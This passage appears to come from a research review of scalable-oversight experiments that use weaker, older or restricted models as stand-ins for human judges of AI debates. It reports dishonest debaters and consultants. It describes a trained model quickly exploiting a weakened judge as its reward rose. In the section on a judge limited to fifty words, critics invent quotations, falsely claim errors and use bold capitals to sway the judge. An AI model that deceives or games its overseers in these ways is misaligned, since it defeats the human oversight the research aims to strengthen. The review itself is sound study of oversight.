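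Michael and colleagues provide better evidence. Their consultants revealed more of the story than their debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but judges were ten percentage points less accurate with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Quotations make up for the hidden text much more reliably when someone with the opposite incentive is also choosing them. Hidden-text experiments can therefore test whether competition brings out evidence, even if they are a poor test of whether a judge can follow a difficult argument.

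That difference may explain why models resembled people here but not in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where debaters had no private document. The two studies also differ in their questions, models and treatment of prior beliefs, so the hidden text is only one possible cause. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise shows the judge both the problem and the proposed answer, so the judge's task is to check the answer rather than recover missing material.

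### Overseers who cannot read everything

The best reply to the objection that hiding the text is artificial is that missing access is a real problem for human overseers. Suppose a property manager asks an AI which of 2,000 forty-page leases forbid dogs. The manager may understand any one lease but will not read 80,000 pages to check the answer. Parrish and colleagues chose long stories as an example of this situation, in which a person could find the answer but only by spending a lot of time. Michael and colleagues hope that debate will help with bodies of knowledge too large for the judge to study, and it is encouraging that their judges needed only a small share of the text.

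However, a manager who is short of time can still open one lease and read the page a debater has cited. The two experiments from 2022 come closest to this situation. People had 90 seconds or five minutes with the story and gained nothing from arguments. Those arguments were short and the judges could not question the writers, so longer debates might do better. But success with a completely hidden text does not prove that debate helps a hurried reader. The set-up also needs a trusted source to quote from. Khan and colleagues note that a stronger model may rely on knowledge from its training that cannot easily be cited or verified with a tool.

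Hiding the source text makes a model judge lack access to evidence, as a non-expert human would, and most of the errors people make under this limit come from that lack. Khan and colleagues examined every debate that their human judges got wrong, and sometimes found more than one cause. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of these debates, and quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer in 26%. Judges misread the debate or overlooked evidence in 25%. False intuitions contributed to only 5% and faulty logic to 2%.

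Those last two causes are rare partly because judges have no firm opinions about questions such as what an alien ship wants. Michael and colleagues caution that they did not test judges with strong existing views. Hiding the text also leaves the model's general knowledge and reasoning intact. A strong model that cannot see the lease still knows that a schedule can override a clause, and can apply that rule as soon as a debater quotes both passages. Many tenants do not know the rule and would have to decide whether to believe the debater who explained it.

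## Smaller and older models as judges

Some experimenters choose a less capable model as the judge and show it everything the debaters see. They usually pick an older model or a smaller one from the same generation. This imitates an overseer who has all the text but may not be able to work out what it implies, which hiding the text would not do. For example, a tenant may have the whole lease and still be unable to tell whether clause 12 or the schedule governs flat 9. The "7B" in a name such as Gemma 7B gives the model's size, which is 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

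### Measuring the gap on the task itself

A lower place on a general leaderboard does not guarantee a gap on the task in the experiment. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, with their skill at four oversight games, one of which was debate with a model as judge. They describe skill at a game as a function of the general rating *g*:

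- skill = *s*₁ when *g* ≤ *g*₁
- skill = *s*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
- skill = *s*₂ when *g* ≥ *g*₂

A model rated below *g*₁ is too weak to play the game properly, and extra ability above *g*₂ brings no benefit. Two judges 300 rating points apart differ in skill by 300α points if both are between these limits, but not at all if both are below *g*₁. The slope α also depends on the questions. Models with higher ratings were better judges of debates on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but hardly better on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

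A more direct way to check the gap in ability is to have both models attempt the task alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports these results for five pairings. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% and the debater it judged, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 74%. On logic puzzles, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 29% and its successor, Opus 4.6, solved 61%. The gap was 32 points between successive releases and 9 points between models that differed more than threefold in size. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that age matters more than size, but it suggests that names and sizes are poor guides to the gap.

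Even these solve rates can mislead, because a judge has to mark answers rather than find them, and marking is often easier. In every pairing, the debater was more accurate at marking solutions than at producing them. The gap that matters for debate is therefore between the debater's accuracy at marking answers and the judge's unaided accuracy at the same task. In two of the five pairings this gap was close to zero, although the debater solved 9 to 13 percentage points more problems than the judge.

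### Nine tasks and four judges in 2024

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran the first broad test of capability gaps between debaters and judges. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, all far weaker than current models. Each of the nine tasks had 128 two-option questions. Debates lasted three rounds. For each turn, the debater wrote four drafts and submitted the one Gemini Pro 1.5 rated most persuasive.

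Three tasks hid a text from the judge: the QuALITY stories, the BoolQ articles, and expert explanations of the answers to very hard science questions from a test called GPQA. Five tasks hid nothing and covered school and college subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the GPQA questions without the explanations. The ninth task combined text with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read. Debate made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy on this task.

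| Judge | Debate against unaided baseline, text hidden | Debate against unaided baseline, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

If debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 3.7% of the time (p = 0.037). Because this was one of several comparisons, it is weak evidence that debate helped any judge when nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate did beat consultancy on these questions, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

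Gemma 7B did not benefit from a debate that quoted an article hidden from it. This is odd because, like every other judge, it did best when it could read the article itself, so it could make some use of the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers train and test chat models on answering questions directly, so weighing two opposing speeches is unfamiliar to the models.

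Weak models may fail to benefit from debates partly because they lack practice at judging them. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* trained GPT-3.5 on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers, and trained a second copy on the same questions without the debates. On 1,000 new questions, the copy without debates scored 69.2% and the one with debates scored up to 75.2%. GPT-4o mini gained about as much. Without this training, GPT-3.5 never beat the copy that saw no debates. Most adults have heard two people argue and decided whom to believe, so the same failure would not be expected of them.

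Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A single consultant convinced judges about as easily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, though only a little when nothing was hidden from the judges.

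### Checking a criticism or repeating it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* revisits the question with stronger models and a different form of debate. A proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a tougher baseline than consultancy with assigned answers, because the proposer always argues for its own answer.

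The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict when it should have. A judge therefore cannot score well by approving everything.

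| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself: no critic → critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
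| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the participants had said. It comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. Each figure is based on 51 to 89 verdicts and could be off by 10 to 13 points, far too little to explain gpt-oss-20B's fall from 82% to 31%.

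In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe an example of each outcome. One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's code rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the code. When a critic was included, it pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. A root with two leaves has subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1, so the sum can't be less than 5. The judge rederived the minimum, traced the case and rejected the code.

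In the other example, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's code gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0 that wasn't in the code, then dismissed the criticism with high confidence. It could have reached the right verdict by rechecking the code.

In all three successful pairings, the critic marked solutions better than the unaided judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to confirm that these conditions explain the results, so that remains a hypothesis. The critic may have helped slightly in the two pairings that showed no gain, since the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 3 to 5 points.

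How much a critic helps depends heavily on how well the judge performs without one. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge of the same programming debates, the gain from the critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores with a critic barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but scores without one rose from 0.692 to 0.805. A simpler prompt for the original judge similarly cut its gain to 7.3 points. The original prompt included an instruction to distrust the proposer's defence, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions when there was no critic. About half of the apparent benefit of debate in this pairing came from the wording of the judge's instructions.

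Two judges can also improve by the same amount while correcting different errors. After reading the critic's first message, Qwen3.5-35B accepted 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and about as many of the right ones as before. Opus 4.5 improved mainly by accepting 33 points more of the right solutions, because on its own it had tended to reject answers that it could not have found itself. The difference matters when judges' verdicts are used to train a model, because accepting a wrong solution rewards flawed work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. To know which judge is the better stand-in for a programmer, a researcher would need to know which of these errors programmers tend to make.

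### When a judge is too weak to stand for a person

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concluded that Gemma 7B was probably too weak a judge to reveal much about debate or consultancy. Elasky and colleagues similarly report that debate did not help judges below a certain capability threshold. Their least capable judges were less likely to check anything, and made more reasoning errors when they did. In the model of Engels and colleagues, such judges are on the lower plateau.

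If a judge below the threshold does no better with debate, either the debate contained nothing useful or the judge could not use what it contained. Only the first would be bad news for human oversight. The n = 0 example is clearly a case of the second, but an experimenter could not tell that from the scores alone. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing a small sample with known answers before relying on debate, to see whether the critic marks better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The same test would show whether a weak judge is fit to stand in for a person.

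There is also an upper limit, because a judge that marks nearly as well as the critic has little to gain. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues likewise found that an extra round of debate helped a judge whose reasoning they had restricted but not a standard one. A useful stand-in must fall between the two limits, and the benefit it shows depends on where it falls. Without human data on the same task, nobody knows where people would fall, so the gains of 14 to 16 points in the successful pairings are not an estimate of what people would gain.

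The threshold also has little to do with how much a judge knows or can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight, yet it made good use of the critic. gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems, which would be beyond most people, but overlooked a missing line of code. Human non-experts often know less than such a model but are better at following an argument and checking simple points. The tenant may know almost no property law but can confirm that a quoted line says "all flats" and that flat 9 is a flat. A small model may know a lot about leases in several countries, including that a schedule can override a clause, and still lose track of which side has answered which point.

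Larger models have this weakness too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined 12 debates about formal logic that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, got wrong. The questions begin with statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask what follows from them, so they require almost no outside knowledge. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 errors they examined on common misconceptions were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its case, a trick that might well work on people too.

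Shrinking a model is therefore a poor way to imitate a tenant. The smaller model loses some knowledge but still has far more than a tenant, and it loses much of the ability to follow an argument, which a tenant needs to benefit from a debate.

### Whether shrinking a model makes it judge more like people

A smaller model might still rate arguments much as people do. *Debatable Intelligence* compared 23 models with human raters on 631 speeches about 76 controversial topics. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5, and the models used the same scale and instructions. Some speeches came from expert human debaters and others from older automatic systems.

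Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worst at matching the human ratings. Within the Qwen family, larger models ranked the sources of the speeches more like people did, with a marked improvement at around 7 billion parameters. In these results, then, using a smaller model did not make the judgments more human.

The level of the scores is a partial exception. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Smaller models were less severe, so Llama-3.1-8B agreed with individual raters' scores better than Llama-3.1-70B did, although it ranked the speeches less well. The order matters more than the level for a judge that has to choose between two arguments. Each human score is also an average over 15 people, which smooths out the kind of extreme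 scores that remain in a single model's ratings.

Studies of other tasks give little reason to expect small models to be more human:

- In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people chose between courses of action in everyday scenarios. Models below 25 billion parameters matched a clear human majority much less often than larger ones did, and when the majority was 80 to 90%, they were often barely better than chance.
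- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used a *New York Times* word puzzle with results from 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The correlation between the words people missed and the words models missed was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.42 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku.
- *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were no better at predicting which exam questions students find hard. Models of all sizes agreed with one another more than with the students' results, and questions that were hard for students were often trivial for models.

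The multiple-choice study by Liu and colleagues is also consistent with this. Its largest model's wrong answers matched students' most common mistakes slightly more often than its smallest model's did.

Models can nevertheless make the same kinds of error as people. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers that large reasoning models and more than 1,700 people gave to an earlier set of ARC puzzles. For each wrong answer, they searched for a short program that would produce it. They found one for about half of the answers in each group, and it was usually only a few edits away from the correct program. Both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple or that fit only some of the examples. One such rule, picking the rightmost object instead of the least common one, fits the first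 two examples but not the third.

This is encouraging for using models as stand-ins, but it gives no reason to prefer small ones, because LeGris and colleagues compared people with some of the most capable open models available. How much a model reasoned also predicted how far it simplified, so it may be better to restrict how much a model reasons than its size.

### Errors that models share with one another

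A model judge also differs from a person in its training. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and they tend to fail on the same questions. If the critic and the judge share a mistaken belief, the critic may not object to a wrong answer and the judge may not doubt it. A person without that belief could catch the error. A person might also be misled by something that would mislead neither model.

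In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The rate was higher when the models came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate.

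They also tested judges that mark other models by their own answers. Such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them, and underrates more accurate models, because it cannot recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Any overseer weaker than the model it judges faces this second problem, which debate is supposed to reduce.

Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models whose errors resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for the three largest. Small judges may therefore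 be especially biased towards models from the same family. Elasky and colleagues used a judge and debater from the same developer in all five pairings they tested.

Shared errors also mean that a panel of models is a poor imitation of a panel of people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together, then:

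effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On this test and two similar ones, panels of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority human label was also the answer key.

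The contrast is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three leading models on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Choosing judges from different developers only sometimes makes their errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found almost no difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families.

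Differences in capability may matter more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, but those of a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07. Because the two kinds of model had average error rates of 11% and 34%, their correlation could not have exceeded about 0.49, but 0.07 is still very low.

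This is an argument for using small judges in oversight experiments. A judge with 7 billion parameters is less likely to share a leading debater's blind spots, which makes it more like an outsider in that respect. But errors that differ from the debater's are not necessarily the errors a human would make. The random-flip control, for example, also makes errors that are mostly unrelated to the debater's.

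### Earlier models as the real overseers

A judge's resemblance to people matters less if people will not do most of the overseeing. *Confirmation bias* describes one plan for such oversight, recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. Developers train a model to predict human preferences and use its feedback to train another model. Increasingly capable models of this kind then help to train the next ones. Engels and colleagues call the general pattern nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

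On this view, Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 is one such step, and the weaknesses to study are Opus 4.5's own, including any it shares with Opus 4.6.

This is a good defence of using older models, but a weaker defence of using very small ones. A developer who wants a model to oversee its successor has no obvious reason to choose one with 4 billion parameters, except to save money. The relevant experiments pair a leading model with its recent predecessor, and of the five pairings above, only the one with Opus does exactly that. In that pairing, debate helped by 15.7 points, but the test used only 120 puzzles.

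Nested oversight also has to succeed at every step. If each of five steps is 90% reliable and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Shorter steps are safer, but the chain then needs more of them. Engels and colleagues estimated that when the final model is 400 rating points above the first overseer, the best achievable success rate is 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for spotting planted flaws in code. These estimates come from simplified games, so they are better for comparing forms of oversight than for predicting real failure rates.

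The chain also depends on people at the start, because someone has to decide whether the first model deserves trust. In recursive reward modelling, the first overseer also learns from human preferences. If people reliably fall for a certain kind of argument, that overseer can learn to approve it and pass the error on. When earlier models act as overseers, people make fewer judgments, but the accuracy of those judgments affects every later model.

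## Limiting the judge's tokens, thinking and memory

An experimenter can also keep a capable model as judge and restrict how much it may think, write, read or remember. Each limit impairs the judge differently, and treating them all as a smaller token budget obscures those differences. None has quite the same effect as time pressure on a person, such as a tenant with five minutes to read a lease.

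| Restriction | What the model judge loses | What a hurried tenant loses instead |
|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought | Working before the verdict | Second thoughts, so the first impression stands |
| Cap on the visible answer | Room to work in the open and give reasons | Very little, since people can think without writing |
| Cap on reading | Everything beyond the cut | Details from all over the document, because the tenant skims |
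| Cap on memory | Everything outside its notes | Exact wording, and the will to go back and check it |

Recent reasoning models write their chain of thought in a section that other participants cannot see. An experimenter can usually switch this thinking off, but the model keeps a good deal of its ability. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model solved 36.4% of a set of formal mathematics problems with thinking off, using about a quarter of the tokens, and 34.8% with thinking on. The comparison favors the model with thinking off, which had several attempts at each problem and a program to pick out a correct one. A model can also move its reasoning into the visible answer, so an experimenter who wants a verdict without deliberation has to cap that answer too. On some tasks, removing the chain of thought may make little difference, since Kenton, Siegel and colleagues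 found in 2024 that chain of thought did not help their model judges.

People who rush tend to make predictable mistakes. For example, if a colony doubles in size every day and reaches full size on day 60, the tempting answer to when it was half that size is day 30, but the right answer is day 59. According to *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, early and small models mostly gave other wrong answers because they had not understood the question. One such answer was that the colony would take 60 days to double.

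Studies that vary how much a model reasons disagree about whether less reasoning makes it more human:

- Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models gather evidence and then decide. Longer reasoning made the models' changes of belief strikingly similar to people's, so a judge without it may weigh a debate in a less human way.
- In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, more reasoning made the strongest models harder to sway with devices such as a default option. Here, removing it has the effect one would expect of haste.
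- *Mind Your Step (by Step)* used six tasks on which deliberation makes people worse. Chain of thought clearly hurt leading models on three of them, so a judge without it could even improve.
- *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that chain of thought protected many models' causal judgments from irrelevant text. But most models lacked a typical human error, which is to doubt one cause too little after learning of another that explains the same event.

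Capping how much the judge can read is a cruder way to imitate a non-expert. If the judge sees only the first twenty pages of the lease, it cannot find the schedule on page 38. A tenant who skims all forty pages might notice the schedule's heading, "Animals", but might also miss the word "one" in clause 12.

### A judge with no chain of thought and fifty words

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues limited both thinking and writing in their training experiment. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. On its own, the judge solved 67% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

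In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution. In debate, the model in training also played a critic, who attacked the solution and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solution didn't get. The critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long critiques. Limiting the critique's length therefore made the judge's verdicts more reliable, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

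Accuracy is a poor gauge of a judge that has started to approve nearly everything, since many of the solutions it approves will be right anyway. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. TN and FP are the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. It is 87% accurate, with a coefficient of 0.69. If it later accepts 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 74%, but its coefficient drops to 0.29.

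At its best, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6% of the held-out problems, and the model trained with one solved 74.7%. A model trained with an answer key in place of the judge reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The comparison uses three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the calculation overstates the certainty of the advantage because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

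The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy and the judge's coefficient fell. With a critic, accuracy and the coefficient held up for much longer. The baseline judge's answers also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although nobody had limited their length and the judge had not changed. The solutions it now received led it to repeat their steps and accept unsupported claims. This resembles human haste more than a word limit does, because the judge had room to check the solutions but did not.

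Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve a problem itself. They plot the decline in its judgment as curves but give no rate. When the weakened judge had only a solution to read, the model being trained very quickly exploited it. Adding a critique helped, but the weakened judge's coefficient was still much less stable than the standard judge's under the same procedure.

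Adding a rebuttal from the solution's author then made up for much of the handicap. The weakened judge's coefficient now fell about as fast as the standard judge's had without a rebuttal, though it started lower. The trained model's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two restrictions, because the judge lost its chain of thought and its long answers together.

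The debates were less reassuring than the scores. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals. The author adopted the same style in the rebuttal, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than before. When the researchers told the critic to mislead, it kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, although the solutions still improved about as much.

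A hurried tenant might also fail to compare a quotation with the text, but the comparison takes a person only seconds, and someone who had caught one invented quotation would probably check the next. The model judge has no memory of earlier debates, so catching an invented quotation in one debate can't make it more likely to check quotations in the next.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge several differences from human oversight, besides the similar training of their judge and the model it judged. Mathematics has checkable answers, but people will have to oversee work that involves values or has no clear right answer, where a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. Their judge also had to judge only the final answer. If it found a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to derive the answer itself to learn whether the solution had reached the right one by luck,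 which is harder than finding the flaw and hardly possible in fifty words.

### A reader who keeps four facts

A judge with a short answer limit can still consult every word it has received, whereas a person on page 38 no longer has page 3 in view. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, imitated this human memory limit in a school reading test with 750 questions about 156 Norwegian texts. They divided 2,359 pupils aged 8 to 11 by class into two halves. The half that served as the target scored 69% on average, and the other half scored 66%. Six models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

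The memory limit has two stages, with a deletion between them:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts, without answering anything. In the "single-pass" version, it has not seen the questions and keeps at most four facts. In the "targeted scanning" version, it sees one question first and keeps at most two facts that seem relevant to it.
2. A program deletes the text. The model receives only its facts and the question, and answers as a fifth-grader would.

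Balog and Bakken took the limit of four from psychological estimates of how many items an adult can hold in mind at once. Children of ten or eleven can hold about as many or fewer. They chose two for scanning because some questions require combining information from two places. Balog and Bakken did not adjust either number to fit the pupils' answers.

They also tested a control similar to the random-flip judge, in which they changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched the pupils'. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B and then Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the two models on which they tried every method. The spread-of-scores column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the pupils' scores, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column gives the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and for the real ones.

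| Simulated pupils | Gap from pupils' average | Spread of scores | Question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 28 and 29 points | 0.68 and 0.71 | 0.24 and 0.29 |
| Two facts, question known | 24 and 24 | 0.48 and 0.47 | 0.46 and 0.45 |
| Four facts, questions unknown | 4 and 3 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Random errors | 0 and 0 | 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.22 and 0.27 |
| Random guessing | 31 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
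| The other half of the pupils | 3 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Keeping four facts brought both models close to the pupils' average and spread. Across all six models, the gap from the average shrank to between 3 and 13 points. Telling the models to get only 65–70% of the questions right was less reliable, because Gemini followed the instruction but Llama ignored it.

However, random errors matched the spread about as well as the memory limit did, so the spread is not evidence of a childlike memory. The memory limit better predicted which questions were hard. Its advantage is small in the table but clearer in the rank correlation, which was about 0.30 for a limit of four facts and below 0.10 for random errors.

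Random guessing matched the pupils' pattern of difficulty better than the four-fact version of any of the six models, probably because of the question format. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes in a list, and pupils also found the box-ticking questions hardest. Some of the resemblance in the last column may therefore come from the format rather than from reading. Targeted scanning matched the pupils' pattern better than guessing did with four of the six models, but by less than 0.05, and it still left every model at least 22 points above the pupils' average. A real match would be closer, as the comparison between the two halves of the pupils shows.

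Targeted scanning came closer to matching pupils on the 82 questions that required them to interpret or reflect on a text. The correlation was 0.56 for Llama and 0.59 for Gemini on these questions, compared with 0.42 and 0.41 on questions that only required finding information. Losing part of the text may produce more childlike errors when an answer depends on combining several facts.

The number of facts mattered more than which facts were chosen. When Balog and Bakken had the models list twelve facts and discarded eight at random, the results were about as good as when the models chose their own four. The best number depended on the purpose. In the single-pass version, allowing more facts moved the scores further from the pupils', while the match on question difficulty stayed the same or improved.

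All twelve facts were sensible, though, and the models paraphrased them accurately. As Balog and Bakken point out, a child may remember an irrelevant detail, miss the point of the text or recall it wrongly. Their method limits how much a reader retains but does not lower the quality of the memory. The model also keeps its knowledge of language and its skill at ruling out implausible options.

The same procedure could weaken a model judge by having it reduce each round of a debate to a few notes and decide from the notes alone. But the notes would probably record each side's best argument correctly, whereas the human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment often missed clear arguments.

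### Whether tokens can stand for minutes

A token limit would be easier to interpret if it corresponded to a time limit. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's running time depends on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). The models used the most tokens on the problems that took people longest. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with people's times at 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 between types.

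A model's reasoning effort and a person's decision time can rise together without a fixed rate for converting one into the other. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) provides figures for attempting a conversion. In that experiment, 1,854 American adults and three models chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a content policy. People took 15.1 seconds on average.

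| Model | Average tokens per choice | Tokens per human second | Equivalent of five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 303 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 898 | 59 | 18,000 |
| Grok 4 | 1,600 | 106 | 32,000 |

Even for one model, the rate depends on how one calculates it. When Grok's reasoning was one standard deviation (1,822 tokens) longer, people took only 1.24 seconds longer, or about 1,470 tokens for each extra second. This is fourteen times the average rate. Token counts are a noisy measure of difficulty, which weakens the relationship, but a researcher setting a limit would still have to choose between the two rates.

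Question length also explains some of the match between tokens and time. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and eight models which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a short story. People took longer on longer items (correlation 0.67). After adjustment for length, the correlation between tokens and time was 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models, so tokens accounted for about 5% to 30% of the remaining variation in human time. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence on judgments about made-up words.

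People's and the model's errors overlapped more clearly in Arthur's experiment. People were 83% accurate on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 48% accurate on those it got wrong. The model had its full reasoning, so a token limit did not cause the overlap.

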